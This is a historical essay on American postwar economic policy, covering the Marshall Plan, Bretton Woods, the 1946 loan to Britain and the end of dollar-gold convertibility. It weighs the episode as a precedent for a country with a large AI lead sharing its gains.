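# The Marshall Plan and Postwar American Hegemony as a Precedent for a Dominant Power Sharing Its Gains

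## The question and the American position in 1945

Under the Marshall Plan, officially the European Recovery Program, the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion in goods and money between 1948 and 1952. The plan is the best known of several ways the United States helped other countries after the Second World War. Washington also lent Britain money on easy terms, helped found the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and promised in the 1949 North Atlantic Treaty to help defend its allies against attack. The United States was then by far the richest country in the world and, until August 1949, the only one with atomic bombs.

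Political scientists call a state in that position a hegemon, meaning it has enough economic and military power to set the main rules under which other states deal with one another. Britain in the nineteenth century is the usual earlier example. A hegemon shares its gains when it gives other states money, market access, protection, technology or a say in decisions that it could have withheld. The United States kept a good deal after 1945, but it also gave away more than it had to, given its relative strength, and historians have argued about the reasons ever since.

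Some writers on AI policy expect one country, most likely the United States, to gain a very large lead in the technology, and they now cite the Marshall Plan as evidence that a dominant country may choose to share its gains. The precedent is encouraging if the United States shared for reasons that a country far ahead in AI would also have, but it has little predictive value if the United States shared because of circumstances peculiar to the 1940s.

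### How far ahead the United States was

American gross national product rose from $88.6 billion in 1940 to $198.7 billion in 1944, according to American Heritage, though rising prices probably account for part of the increase. American civilians lived more normally during the war than those of any other major combatant, while Germany and Japan ended it with their economies in ruins. In 1948 the United States accounted for roughly 45% of the world's industrial production. Its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) was nearly twice that of Britain, Germany, France and Japan combined. Historians commonly estimate that the United States held about two-thirds of the world's monetary gold at the end of the war. Governments settled their debts with one another in gold or dollars, so a country that had run out of both could not pay for imports.

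The United States was less dominant militarily than economically. It was the only country with the atomic bomb until 1949, but the bomb did not get the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe. The sociologist Jeffrey Kentor scored the great powers on output, output per person and military spending. *The Trajectory of the United States in the World-System* (Chase-Dunn, Giem and colleagues, 2002) summarises his estimates that in 1950 the American economy was more than three times the size of the Soviet one, while the two countries' military strength was almost identical.

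Estimates of the American share of world output vary widely. Using the economic historian Angus Maddison's GDP estimates, Chase-Dunn and colleagues found that the share peaked at 35% in 1944 and then fell quickly. Lichtenberg (2026), describing a Bank of America Institute chart in *Fortune*, puts the postwar peak at nearly a third. An American official wrote in 1948 that the United States had half of the world's wealth, a much larger figure that people still repeat.

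Part of the discrepancy comes from the difference between wealth and GDP. Wealth is the value of the houses, factories, land and gold that a country owns, while GDP is the value of what it produces in a year. A country that had escaped bombing could easily hold a larger share of the world's wealth than of its GDP. However, the official gave no source for his figure of half, and he may have meant income or production.

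The method of converting currencies matters more. Each country's output can be converted into dollars at the exchange rate or at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices. If a haircut in a poor country costs a tenth of what it costs in Chicago, it adds a tenth as much to world output at the exchange rate but about the same amount at purchasing power parity. Purchasing power parity, which Maddison used, therefore raises the measured output of poor countries and lowers the American share. The World Bank figure in GZERO Media's *An American Sense of Scale* puts the United States at 36.4% of world output in 1970. That is higher than the wartime peak in Maddison's data, although Europe and Japan had had twenty-five years to recover by then.

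The size of the effect can be estimated roughly. *U.S. versus The World (GDP)* (Lawrence 2018) gives the American share as 26% in 1990 and 31% in 2000, figures high enough to suggest that he converted at exchange rates. On Maddison's data the share was 21 to 22% through most of that period. Scaling up the 1944 peak in the same proportions gives about 40 to 50%. This estimate is crude, because governments in the 1940s fixed and rationed their currencies and exchange rates often meant little. Still, half is at the top of the plausible range for the peak, and by 1948 the peak had passed.

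The lower figure is also uncertain, because Chase-Dunn and colleagues had to interpolate world output for the years in which Maddison had no total. Their 1944 share therefore compares well-measured American output, which was booming, with an estimated world total. When Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025) repeated the calculation with newer data in *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective*, they had no 1945 figures for China or Russia and used data from the nearest years instead. A range of one-third to one-half, depending on the method, is about as precise as the evidence allows.

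Even the low estimate of the American share far exceeds Britain's peak on the same data, about 9% of world output in 1899. But the rest of the world still produced half or more of world output in 1945, and the United States could not buy or control all of it.

### Kennan's disparity

The puzzle of American conduct is clearest in PPS/23, the State Department's *Report by the Policy Planning Staff* of February 1948. The figure of one half comes from George Kennan, the diplomat who headed that staff, who wrote that Americans "have about 50% of the world's wealth but only 6.3% of its population". He wrote that their real task in the coming period was to find a pattern of relationships that would "permit us to maintain this position of disparity" without damage to national security, and that they could not afford "the luxury of altruism and world-benefaction".

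Taken alone, Kennan's wish to preserve the gap between Americans and everyone else reads as a programme for keeping everything, but in the same paper he also supported giving foreigners a very large sum. He had helped to plan the Marshall Plan, which Congress was then debating, and he complained that Congress was taking too long over it. He wanted the State Department to refuse responsibility for a programme that came out "too little, too late, or both".

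The famous passage's place in the paper removes some of the contradiction. It comes from the section on the Far East, where Kennan thought the United States was badly over-extended. He wanted to wind up American commitments in China and concentrate on keeping Japan and the Philippines in reliable hands. For Europe he suggested nearly the opposite, an economic association between a Western European union, including Britain, and the United States and Canada. It would be so close that it would need a substantial degree of currency and customs union and fairly free migration across the Atlantic. The United States never offered anything so generous. He also suggested that the Western Europeans might jointly develop and exploit their African colonies, which would have made Africans pay for Europe's recovery.

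So Kennan was most determined to keep the disparity with Asia, and he was willing to narrow the one with Western Europe. This makes his position coherent, but it leaves open why some countries qualified and others did not. PPS/23 is also limited evidence, because it was a single staff paper offering advice, and Kennan himself complained that the public and part of his own department held more idealistic views than he did.

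### Six motives

Great wealth does not by itself lead a state to share. Chase-Dunn and Zhai date the point at which the American economy overtook the British one to about 1850, and they find an earlier peak in the American share of world output in 1929. The United States was thus already the largest economy by far after the First World War, and the Senate still refused to let it join the League of Nations. Something other than size had changed by the late 1940s. Six motives could account for it, and several may have operated at once:

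- A rival. A leading state that competes with another great power for the loyalty of third countries has reason to outbid it. Kennan's conclusions in PPS/23 began with the threat from "the men in the Kremlin".
- Trading partners. Exporters need customers who can pay. Postwar Europe had a dollar gap, a shortage of the dollars it needed to buy American food, fuel and machinery, and American money could come back to the United States as orders.
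- Security. A leading state may want to prevent wars that would draw it in, whoever starts them. Kennan feared another German attempt to dominate Europe as well as a Russian one, and he favoured a European federation as a guard against both.
- The consent of weaker states. Rules cost less to maintain when other governments accept them. On Germany, Kennan advised the United States to temper its own policies in order to win the support of Germany's western neighbours, where it might have acted alone.
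- Domestic politics and ideas. Congress, voters, business lobbies and beliefs about democracy or duty all shape what a government gives. Kennan mostly regarded them as an obstacle, and conceded that public enthusiasm for the United Nations might have left Washington no choice but to build its policy around it.
- Low cost. A very rich state can give sums that transform the recipient and that its own taxpayers barely notice. In Asia, Kennan thought, the cost was too high: holding back communism there would take more of the national effort than Americans would ever concede.

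Low cost differs somewhat from the other motives because it makes a gift possible but gives no reason to make it. The presence of a rival and the wish for security are also hard to separate in the 1940s, because the Soviet Union was the rival and also a reason the United States wanted security. Telling the motives apart requires cases in which some were present and others absent. Theories of hegemony differ largely over which motives lead a dominant power to share its gains.

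### The precedent in writing about AI

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (michel, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes "strategic benefit-sharing", in which the American government would offer other states money, security guarantees, seats in decision-making bodies or supervised use of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) in return for commitments. Some states might join a coalition with common safety rules. Others might agree not to race, which would leave the United States far enough ahead to slow down and work on safety. Michel cites the Marshall Plan as proof that such bargains have worked. American aid and technology helped Western Europe to recover, and in exchange the United States got stronger alliances, markets for its goods, the spread of democratic capitalism and a calmer continent. Those returns correspond to at least four of the six motives.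 Michel does not ask how many of them Washington needed before it would act, and the inference from 1948 to AI depends on the answer.

The post is more careful about what the leader would be giving away. Benefit-sharing makes the recipient better off without much changing the balance of power between giver and recipient, while power-sharing changes that balance. Cash is benefit-sharing, and so is access to a model over a connection that the provider can monitor and cut off. Handing over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system and let anyone who holds them run it without permission, is power-sharing, as is granting a veto over which systems the leader builds. The nearest equivalents in the 1940s would be a shipload of wheat for benefit-sharing and the design of an atomic bomb for power-sharing. Michel admits that the line is blurry, because a large enough grant that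 the giver cannot take back also shifts power. A rebuilt steel industry might well be such a grant.

Benefits alone may not persuade a state to give up something as valuable as its own advanced AI programme, since it would be left with little if the leader later broke the bargain. This worry is greatest under a decisive AI lead, an advantage so large that no other state or coalition could prevent the leader from getting its way. Such a leader could break any promise without consequences, and michel leaves open how anyone could make its promises believable.

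A 2026 post from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates the scale of dominance some writers have in mind, with the United States producing 99% of world GDP. The post advises middle powers, states with real economic or diplomatic weight that are neither the leading AI power nor its main rival, such as Britain, Japan or South Korea, to bargain now, while the United States still needs their chips and their support against China. By comparison, the American lead in 1945 was large but far from decisive. The United States faced a rival with an enormous army, and it traded with the rest of the world, which produced at least as much as it did.

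Other writers use the name more loosely. In *An AI Marshall Plan*, a column for the news site Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2025) apply it to an American-led alliance against China and to a programme of infrastructure and retraining at home. The domestic programme has little to do with giving anything to foreigners. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, published by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists motives closer to those of 1948. GovAI notes that some analysts in leading AI states may want to share benefits to strengthen partnerships, counter adversaries' influence, or make access conditional on common safety standards. Critics writing in Tech Policy Press, an online journal, expect such sharing to reinforce the concentration of power in the leading states.

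The critics and the advocates can both be right, because a gift can enrich a country and leave it as dependent as before. An account of any episode of sharing should therefore establish what the stronger state gave, what it kept, what terms it attached and which of the six motives it acted on. In the late 1940s the United States gave Western Europe grain, coal and machine tools but kept the atomic bomb from every ally, even Britain, whose scientists had helped to build it.

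## Bretton Woods and the 1946 loan to Britain

American officials made most of their plans for the postwar economy while the Soviet Union was still an ally. Between 1944 and early 1947 they helped found two international lending bodies, wrote off most of what Britain owed for wartime supplies, lent it $3.75 billion and drafted rules for world trade. Containment, the policy of preventing the spread of Soviet power and communist government, did not yet guide American decisions, so these years are the closest thing to a test of how the United States used its lead before it had a rival to compete with. The test is imperfect, because relations with Moscow were already worsening by 1946 and some members of Congress voted with that in mind.

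The planners were thinking mostly about the 1930s. Raymond Mikesell, then a young economist at the American Treasury, attended many of the negotiations. He wrote in *The Bretton Woods Debates* (1994) that officials in Washington believed the Depression, trade barriers and unpaid debts from the First World War had contributed to German and Japanese aggression. They wanted stable exchange rates, equal access to markets and convertibility, the right to exchange one currency freely for another, above all for dollars. American exporters stood to gain from all three. Washington had already made Britain promise equal treatment in return for Lend-Lease, the programme that supplied America's wartime allies without asking for cash. Britain would have to give up imperial preference, the lower tariffs that it and its empire charged on one another's goods.

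### Keynes's overdraft and White's fund

A country that runs out of gold and dollars must cut its imports, and its trading partners then lose sales. In April 1943 the British and American governments each published a plan for lending to countries in this position. John Maynard Keynes, an economist advising the British Treasury, wrote one, and Harry Dexter White of the American Treasury wrote the other.

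Keynes wanted a bank for central banks, the International Clearing Union. Countries would settle their debts to one another in bancor, a new currency that would exist only as entries in the union's books. A country in deficit would run an overdraft, and the country it had bought from would receive bancor in its account. Members would not have to pay anything in at the start. In *Proposals for an International Clearing Union*, Keynes (1942) compared the arrangement with ordinary banking, in which one customer's idle deposit finances another's business and the depositor is no worse off.

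Under White's plan for a stabilisation fund, every member would pay gold and its own currency into a pool, and a country short of dollars could buy some from the pool with more of its own currency. This amounted to a loan, but the fund could lend only the dollars it had unless the United States agreed to supply more. Ed Conway, quoted in a review by Schuler, compares Keynes's version to a health spa that any country might visit without shame, and White's to a hospital emergency department.

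Riddle (1943), in *British and American Plans for International Currency Stabilization*, compared the two plans for the National Bureau of Economic Research, using White's revised draft of that summer. The main differences were these:

| | Keynes's clearing union | White's stabilisation fund |
|---|---|---|
| Source of credit | Overdrafts in bancor | Gold and currencies paid in by members |
| Total of members' quotas | About $30 billion | At least $5 billion |
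| Most the United States could have to lend | Nearly $26 billion | About $2 billion |
| Who had to adjust | Mainly the borrower, but lenders paid a small charge and had to discuss remedies | The borrower, although the fund could send a lender recommendations |
| Votes | By quota: United States 14%, Britain 16%, whole British Empire 35% | 100 per country plus one per $1 million of quota, with no country above 20% |

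The $26 billion, twice what the Marshall Plan later cost, is a worst case in which every other country borrows to its limit and only the United States is in surplus. The American Treasury's own worst case was $30 billion, because its economists assumed larger quotas. The British replied that Canada and Latin America would also have surpluses, that Washington could hold down its own exports, and that the union's board could restrain heavy borrowers. One Treasury economist objected that, by the same reasoning, Iceland might have to lend nearly 300 times its annual output, a figure that also shows how unrealistic the worst case was. Riddle still thought that lending might reach half the theoretical limit after some years. Congress would have had no say over the amount.

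Keynes, like the Americans, was serving his own country's interests. Britain expected to be a borrower, and his formula would have given the British Empire two and a half times as many votes as the United States, the most likely lender. His 1942 draft also suggested that the founders (the United States, Britain and perhaps Russia) might be able to outvote everyone else for the first five years.

### A country in deficit

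Suppose a country has a quota of $100 million and spends $25 million a year more in the United States than it earns there. Under the 1942 version of Keynes's plan, it overdraws $25 million in the first year, a quarter of its quota and the most it may add in a year without permission. At the end of the second year it owes $50 million and may devalue its currency by up to 5% without asking. To go further it needs the consent of the board, which may demand a larger devaluation, controls on money leaving the country, or some of the country's gold. In the third year it also pays a charge of about half a million dollars. At the end of the fourth year it reaches its $100 million ceiling, and if it then cannot reduce the debt, the board can eventually declare it in default.

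As a creditor, the United States would have faced milder pressure than a debtor. A country whose credit stayed above half its quota for a year had to discuss remedies with the board, such as cutting tariffs, raising wages or lending abroad, but it kept the final decision. It also paid 1% a year on any balance above a quarter of its quota and a further 1% on anything above half. On Riddle's figures the American quota would have been about $4.2 billion, so an average credit of $3 billion would have cost roughly $29 million a year, slightly under 1%. Even so, Riddle found it hard to imagine the United States agreeing to pay interest on money it was owed, though the automatic lending would have cost Americans far more than the charge.

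Under White's first draft, the same country would have received less credit. It would have paid $25 million in gold and $75 million in its own currency and government securities, and could then have drawn $75 million in foreign money, enough for three years at $25 million a year. Because it had paid $25 million in gold, its net credit would have been $50 million, half of what Keynes offered on the same quota. The fund could also restrict a member that was doing too little to correct its deficit, but nothing obliged the lender to change its own policies.

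The plans also differed in whether a surplus with one country could offset a deficit with another, which mattered a good deal to Britain. If the country had a $25 million surplus with France as well as its deficit with the United States, the two would have cancelled out in Keynes's union and it would have borrowed nothing. In White's fund it might have been left with francs it could not turn into dollars, and so had to borrow dollars even though its trade as a whole was in balance.

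White made one concession to debtors, the scarce-currency clause. If the fund ran short of dollars, it could ration them, and members could then limit their dollar purchases. The clause embarrassed the American delegation because it allowed the discrimination against American goods that the scheme was meant to end. White assured people that the fund would never need it.

### What the conference gave Washington and what it gave others

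Delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944 and wrote the charters of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The British and Americans had settled the main points beforehand, largely on White's terms. The Americans rejected the clearing union but enlarged the fund. Under the final *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945, U.S. Statutes at Large), a member could normally buy foreign currency worth up to a quarter of its quota each year until the Fund held twice the quota in the member's own money. The country in the example could draw $25 million a year for five years, or $125 million in all, for a net credit of $100 million after subtracting the gold it had paid in.

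Keynes would have lent it as much on the same quota, but his quotas were larger. Britain's quota in the Fund was $1.3 billion, whereas Keynes's formula would have given it nearly $5 billion. The Fund's quotas totaled about $8.8 billion, of which the United States contributed $2.75 billion. According to Mikesell, White aimed for a figure of about that size because it matched a reserve that the Treasury already had, so Congress would not have to appropriate new money.

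The quotas also determined the votes, and Washington decided most of the important quotas in advance. In April 1943 White asked Mikesell for a formula, based on trade, reserves and national income, that would rank the wartime allies in an order President Roosevelt had already chosen: the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. Mikesell tried dozens of weightings and chose some of his national income estimates to help produce that order. He could not get France below China, so officials changed the figures. At the conference Mikesell told delegates that the procedure was scientific and kept the formula to himself. Pierre Mendès-France, the head of the French delegation, was furious that France's quota was smaller than China's.

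Each member of the Fund received 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of its quota. If all 44 countries had joined, the United States would have had about 28% of the votes. Several had not joined by 1946, and *Power Relations in the International Monetary Fund* (Leech 1998) puts the actual American share that year at 33% and Britain's at just over 15%. A change in quotas needed a four-fifths majority, so the United States could block it alone. It had insisted on these special majorities to get a veto. Keynes objected that a high threshold would also let small groups of other countries block decisions, and Leech's calculations support his objection. The World Bank used a similar formula, with one extra vote per $100,000 share. The United States could refuse to let the Bank lend the dollars it had subscribed, but it could not veto a loan.

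The agreement also put the dollar at the centre of the system. Members had to state the value of their currencies in gold or in dollars at the July 1944 gold price of 35 dollars an ounce. In practice, other governments tied their money to the dollar and the United States tied the dollar to gold. Since other countries would want to hold dollars in reserve, the United States could pay some of its foreign bills in money it issued itself. Both institutions were based in Washington. Keynes had wanted international civil servants to run the Fund from day to day, but the Americans secured a full-time board of directors, chosen by member governments, that could judge each request to borrow.

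Other countries still gained a good deal. They won a right to credit that had not existed before the war, though the Fund could limit a member whose borrowing it thought improper. The Fund could not object if a member changed its exchange rate by up to 10%, and if the member needed a larger change to correct a fundamental imbalance, the Fund could not refuse on the grounds that it disliked the member's social policies. White's first draft would have given the United States a veto over every exchange rate change, but foreign delegates made him give it up. Members could also keep their currency controls during a transition period after the war. The 250 basic votes gave small countries a slightly larger voice than their contributions alone would have, although *The Governance* (2024), a paper on how the Fund makes decisions, records that these votes fell from 12.4% of the total to 2.1% as quotas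 grew.

The Americans also made concessions to keep the Soviet Union in. Moscow wanted a large quota in the Fund, which brought borrowing rights, but at first refused to subscribe as much to the Bank, which mostly brought costs. The United States, Canada and China raised their own subscriptions to fill the gap, partly for the benefit of Latin American countries that also wanted to pay less. At the closing session Moscow accepted the full amount. The Soviet delegation signed the final document, but the Soviet Union never ratified the agreements and so joined neither body. Mikesell never learned of an official reason, but he thought that Soviet leaders were withdrawing from the capitalist world and feared that officials who worked with Westerners would become less loyal. Washington offered the Soviet Union the third-largest quota in the Fund in 1944, so it cannot have designed the institutions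 to contain the Soviets.

Congress was harder to win over than the delegates. New York bankers disliked the Fund, and Senator Robert Taft said that lending through it to poor and unstable countries meant "pouring money down a rat hole". The Treasury sent speakers around the country to promise that stable currencies would help prevent a third world war. Mikesell, who gave many of these speeches, later called them litanies of unrealistic promises. He thinks the Act passed in July 1945 more because of party loyalty and its association with peace than because of belief in its economics.

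### The loan to Britain

Britain ended the war with widespread shortages and too few exports to pay for the imports it needed. It also owed several billion pounds, known as the sterling balances, to countries such as India and Egypt, which had supplied it on credit during the war. In August 1945, within days of Japan's surrender, President Harry Truman ended Lend-Lease. The programme had been a wartime measure, but the British had hoped for a more gradual end, and American officials had made little provision for what would follow.

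Keynes went to Washington in September to ask for $6 billion, preferably as a gift. He got a loan of $3.75 billion, a compromise between the State Department's $4 billion and the Treasury's $3.5 billion. Britain would repay it at 2% interest in fifty annual instalments of about $119 million, starting in December 1951. The United States also wrote off more than $20 billion of Lend-Lease aid and, by Mikesell's account, handed over some $6.5 billion of American property in Britain. In exchange, Britain took on a further debt of just over $600 million. Most of what the United States gave Britain was therefore a write-off of supplies that both countries had already used to fight the war.

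The conditions were much harsher than the Fund's. Within a year of the agreement taking effect, Britain had to let people in the sterling area (the countries that kept their reserves in pounds) exchange the pounds they earned from current trade for dollars. It also had to stop using import quotas to discriminate against American goods, with certain exceptions, and to reach a settlement of the sterling balances. Two Treasury officials, Edward Bernstein and Ansel Luxford, had advised against tying the loan to early convertibility of those balances. White opposed the loan itself. He told Mikesell that Britain had enough gold and that a large sum to "bribe" it into keeping the rules would weaken support for Bretton Woods. Keynes complained to the House of Lords that the Americans had driven a hard bargain and ignored what Britain had spent before Lend-Lease began, but he urged the Lords to accept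 the loan.

The administration's case to Congress was mostly commercial. The loan would make the pound convertible and open the sterling area to American exporters, and without it Parliament was unlikely to ratify Bretton Woods. Bankers who had opposed the Fund supported the loan, as did the Chamber of Commerce. But a poll in June 1946 found that only 10% of the public approved of it without qualification, and some people thought the country was paying twice for the same British promise. Mikesell cites the historian Richard Gardner, who argued that worsening relations with the Soviet Union played a major part in getting the loan through Congress. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican, told his colleagues that the loan would help resist Soviet influence in Europe.

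The administration had agreed the terms by December 1945, mainly to get its trade rules accepted. Congress voted in the summer of 1946, when many members had become alarmed about Moscow, which helps to explain why they passed an unpopular loan. It is difficult to know whether the loan would have failed without the Soviet threat, since business support was strong. The episode suggests that the commercial motive alone persuaded officials and bankers much more easily than it persuaded voters.

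The loan condition that Americans cared about most was that Britain make the pound convertible, which it did on 15 July 1947. Holders of pounds around the world hurried to exchange them for dollars, because the United States was the main supplier of the goods they wanted. Britain lost dollars so fast that it suspended convertibility on 20 August, with most of the loan already spent. The United States had required convertibility before Britain's economy had recovered enough to sustain it. Other European countries were also short of dollars, and Europe's dollar shortage became one of the reasons for Marshall aid.

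### The trade organisation that failed and the agreement that lasted

White's first draft of 1942 would have given his fund a say over members' tariffs. He dropped the idea, partly because the State Department had its own plans for trade. Britain endorsed the main points of those plans as part of the loan settlement. The plans led to the charter of an International Trade Organization (ITO), which 53 countries signed at Havana in March 1948. The charter covered employment, cartels, commodity agreements and foreign investment as well as tariffs. To get so many signatures, the negotiators allowed many exceptions, including ones for poor countries protecting new industries and for countries short of foreign currency.

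Because of these exceptions, the ITO lost its natural supporters in the United States. American businesses that wanted open markets thought the charter bound the United States more tightly than other countries and gave their foreign investments too little protection. Protectionists disliked any international body with authority over American trade. By the time Congress considered the charter, it had already approved the Marshall Plan and the North Atlantic Treaty, and it never voted on the ITO. In December 1950 the Truman administration announced that it would stop asking Congress to approve the charter.

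The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) survived because Truman did not need that vote. Twenty-three countries had negotiated it in Geneva in 1947 as a stopgap until the ITO existed. Congress had already authorised the president to cut American tariffs by up to half in return for cuts by others, so he could bring the agreement into force on his own. GATT had no budget for Congress to approve, and governments could keep existing laws that conflicted with many of its rules. Britain kept most of its imperial preferences, and in 1955 the United States obtained a waiver for its own limits on farm imports. GATT was a modest way of sharing the American market, since Americans got something back for each tariff they cut. The World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

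### Closing the gold window

The monetary system took much longer to start working than its founders had promised. Most Western European currencies became convertible only at the end of 1958. By then the rest of the world was building up dollars, which foreign governments could exchange for gold at the American Treasury at $35 an ounce, an arrangement known as the gold window. During the 1960s Americans spent heavily abroad on imports, investment and the military, and foreigners came to hold more dollars than the United States could redeem in gold.

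The United States could have protected its gold by raising interest rates and cutting spending, roughly what the Fund would have expected of any other country in deficit. Instead, President Richard Nixon, facing an election the following year, stopped converting foreign governments' dollars into gold on 15 August 1971 without consulting the Fund. He also put a 10% surcharge on imports until other governments agreed to raise the value of their currencies, which they did that December. In 1943 the Americans had rejected a small charge meant to make surplus countries share the burden of adjustment, but in 1971, when West Germany and Japan had the surpluses, Washington imposed a much larger penalty to get the same result. By 1973 the major currencies were floating against one another.

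The American promise to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold lasted 27 years from the conference, but only about twelve and a half from the time European currencies became convertible. The United States kept the promise until doing so would have meant a slower economy at home. No other government could stop it from breaking the promise, because the Fund's main sanction was to refuse to lend, and the United States could pay its bills in its own currency. Other explanations are possible, including that Europe and Japan had recovered by 1971 and needed the arrangement less, but Nixon acted when the burden of keeping the promise became pressing.

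The parts of the system that cost Americans little and left them in control have lasted much longer. By 1996, according to Leech, the American share of votes in the Fund had fallen to 18%, too small to block a four-fifths majority. But the threshold for the most important decisions had by then risen to 85%, so the United States kept its veto. Member governments agreed in 2010 to give larger quotas to China and other growing economies. The reform needed the consent of the American Congress and was not approved until December 2015, according to the Atlantic Council (2022), a Washington think tank.

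## Why Washington chose the Marshall Plan, 1947–48

American officials had expected the British loan, the Fund and the World Bank to support Europe until normal trade resumed. The British economist Alec Cairncross writes in *Marshall Plan* that by the spring of 1947 many people in Washington thought this aid had been too small to secure recovery. A severe winter had made matters worse. On 21 February Britain told Washington that it could no longer support the Greek government against communist rebels or help Turkey. On 12 March Truman asked Congress for $400 million for the two countries and promised support to free peoples resisting armed minorities or outside pressure. This promise, soon called the Truman Doctrine, publicly committed the United States to containment. The officials who worked out the Marshall Plan over the next three months therefore had a rival in mind from the start, unlike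 the planners of Bretton Woods.

### The dollar gap

Western Europe needed American goods but had little to sell in return, so it quickly ran through its dollars, as Rosier (2021) explains in *Debt Diplomacy and Trust*. On 28 May 1947, William Clayton, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told colleagues that Europe would run a $5 billion dollar deficit that year just to keep up a minimum standard of living, according to the State Department's *Summary of Discussion on Problems of Relief, Rehabilitation and Reconstruction of Europe*. He said it needed 30 million tons of American coal at $20 a ton and 12 million tons of grain at more than $100 a ton, a total of at least $1.8 billion, or over a third of the deficit.

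Europe had its own coal and farmland, but Clayton thought it had to import so much because trade between town and country had broken down. Factories short of fuel and machinery made too few goods for farmers to buy. Farmers saw no point in selling grain for money that bought nothing they wanted, so they fed the grain to their animals or turned their fields over to grazing. Cities ran short of bread, and governments spent their dollars on American wheat, which left fewer for the fuel and machinery the factories needed. A large enough supply of dollars from outside could break the cycle by letting governments buy both wheat and machinery.

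### Kennan's memorandum and Clayton's

George Marshall, the wartime army chief who had become secretary of state in January, spent six weeks that spring at a conference in Moscow on the future of Germany and Austria. According to *The Foreign Service Journal* (2004), he came away convinced that the Soviets wanted a complete breakdown in Europe. The day after his return he told Kennan to set up the Policy Planning Staff.

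The Policy Planning Staff started work on 5 May. Ten days later it agreed that Western Europe was the most crucial problem for American security and that the problem was political and economic, not military, apart from the need to keep American forces effective. Kennan then listed tentative principles in *Memorandum by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff*. The Europeans should draw up their own scheme of economic cooperation, and American aid should support it for four or five years, until Western Europe no longer needed charity. Where there was no real prospect of repayment, the United States should make grants and say so, a clear break with the British loan. Recipients should guarantee that communists could not sabotage or misuse the aid, and Washington should be able to stop it at once. The programme should also encourage a political association of Western European states and allow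 Czechoslovakia and other countries under Soviet influence to join later.

Three of the six motives account for most of this: the rival, security and the consent of weaker states. Kennan did not mention American exports. He did think about American voters, and proposed a quick campaign called "Coal for Europe", in which Americans would go without bread on certain days and send the food to mining districts, perhaps with veterans or union members accompanying it. In the staff's first formal paper, dated 23 May, he wrote that Europe's difficulties stemmed largely from the war, not from communist activity, but that communists were exploiting the crisis and their further success would endanger American security.

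Clayton, who had made a fortune in cotton, reached a similar programme by a different route. At trade talks in Geneva that spring, he learned that France and Italy were running out of money to pay for wheat. He wrote his memorandum on the flight home, and it reached Marshall on 27 May. He wrote that millions of people in Europe's cities were slowly starving, and that if Europe ran out of dollars, the United States would lose the markets for its surplus production and face "unemployment, depression" and a badly unbalanced budget on top of its war debt. The passage is the clearest statement of the trading motive in the planning papers, and Daniel Ford (2006), who quotes it in *The Clayton Theorem*, complains that textbooks have relied on it ever since.

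In the same memorandum Clayton insisted that the United States "must run this show". He explained years later, in *The Reminiscences of William Lockart Clayton* (1962), that he was thinking of the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA), which had sent supplies to countries damaged by the war. The recipients had votes in UNRRA while the United States paid most of the bill, and Clayton thought the organisation extravagant. Congress agreed, and he got UNRRA's last appropriation, of a billion dollars or more, only by promising that the organisation would close on a fixed date. So he put American control ahead of the recipients' consent, partly because he doubted that Congress would pay on other terms.

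Clayton had made the export argument before, though not consistently. Early in 1947 he drafted a speech for Truman warning that the country could avoid economic disaster in later years only if the world had enough dollars to buy American goods, but Ford reports that the final version left this out. In early March Clayton wrote a private note calling for $5 billion in aid, which he justified by the Soviet threat and the country's ability to afford it. He wrote that Americans would take the lead only if they were shocked into it, and that otherwise they had better stay at home and prepare for a third world war. He later recalled that the note grew out of the crisis in Greece and Turkey. According to Ford, it mentioned the American economy only to mock the idea that a country with the highest living standards in its history could not afford to help.

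### The meeting of 28 May

The day after Marshall received the memorandum, the heads of the State Department's offices met to discuss it. Clayton repeated the economic argument and asked for $6 to $7 billion a year for three years. He also argued that Western Europe could recover without Eastern Europe, which would have to sell its coal and grain to the west anyway to earn foreign currency for goods it could get only there. The officials concluded that a European economic federation was feasible without the eastern countries, but they still wanted to let those countries in if they stopped orienting their economies almost exclusively towards Moscow. They seem to have wanted this mainly for political reasons, since on Clayton's argument the west did not need the east to join.

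State Department officials disagreed about who should write the plan. Kennan wanted the Europeans to take responsibility for it, because otherwise its enemies would blame the United States for every failure. Benjamin Cohen and Willard Thorp doubted that European governments could agree among themselves or produce a sound plan. Charles Bohlen, a Soviet specialist, suggested pressing the Europeans hard to plan together and telling them that Washington could not politically offer aid on any other basis. Marshall more or less adopted this approach, which reflected partly deference to weaker states and partly fear of Congress.

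The same fear came up in an argument about the United Nations. Clayton thought its Economic Commission for Europe was useless as a forum because Moscow would block everything there. Dean Rusk, another official at the meeting, replied that bypassing the United Nations again might turn the public against the whole programme.

### The Harvard speech

Bohlen drafted Marshall's Harvard speech of 5 June from papers by Kennan and Clayton. Most of the economics, including the example of the farmer who stops selling his grain, came from Clayton. Marshall left out the warning of a depression and said only that the consequences for the American economy "should be apparent to all". According to the text in the George C. Marshall Foundation's *The Speech*, he presented the policy as a fight against hunger, poverty and chaos and denied that it was aimed at any country or doctrine. He tied European recovery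 to peace, which is the security motive, and said that the initiative must come from Europe. He alluded to the Soviet Union only in warning that governments or parties that tried to prolong human misery for political profit would meet American opposition.

*Harvard Magazine* notes that Marshall never mentioned communism in his speech and gave no sum or duration. He had tactical reasons for both omissions. Larry Bland writes in *Marshall and the "Plan"* that Marshall wanted to avoid comparisons with the Truman Doctrine, which had led many Democrats in Congress to complain that the president had presented them with a decision already made. So Marshall agreed to treat aid as a practical problem and to leave the plan to the Europeans. Because he trimmed the speech with Congress in mind, it is weak evidence of what he privately wanted.

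### Molotov leaves Paris

Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, heard a BBC report of Marshall's speech and contacted his French counterpart, Georges Bidault, the next day. They invited Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, to talks in Paris at the end of June. Molotov wanted each country to add up its own needs and send the list to Washington, which would then pay. But the Americans had required the recipients to form a joint committee to examine one another's requests and discuss trade. For Moscow, that would have meant letting Western governments inspect the Soviet economy and giving the countries it dominated another centre of influence.

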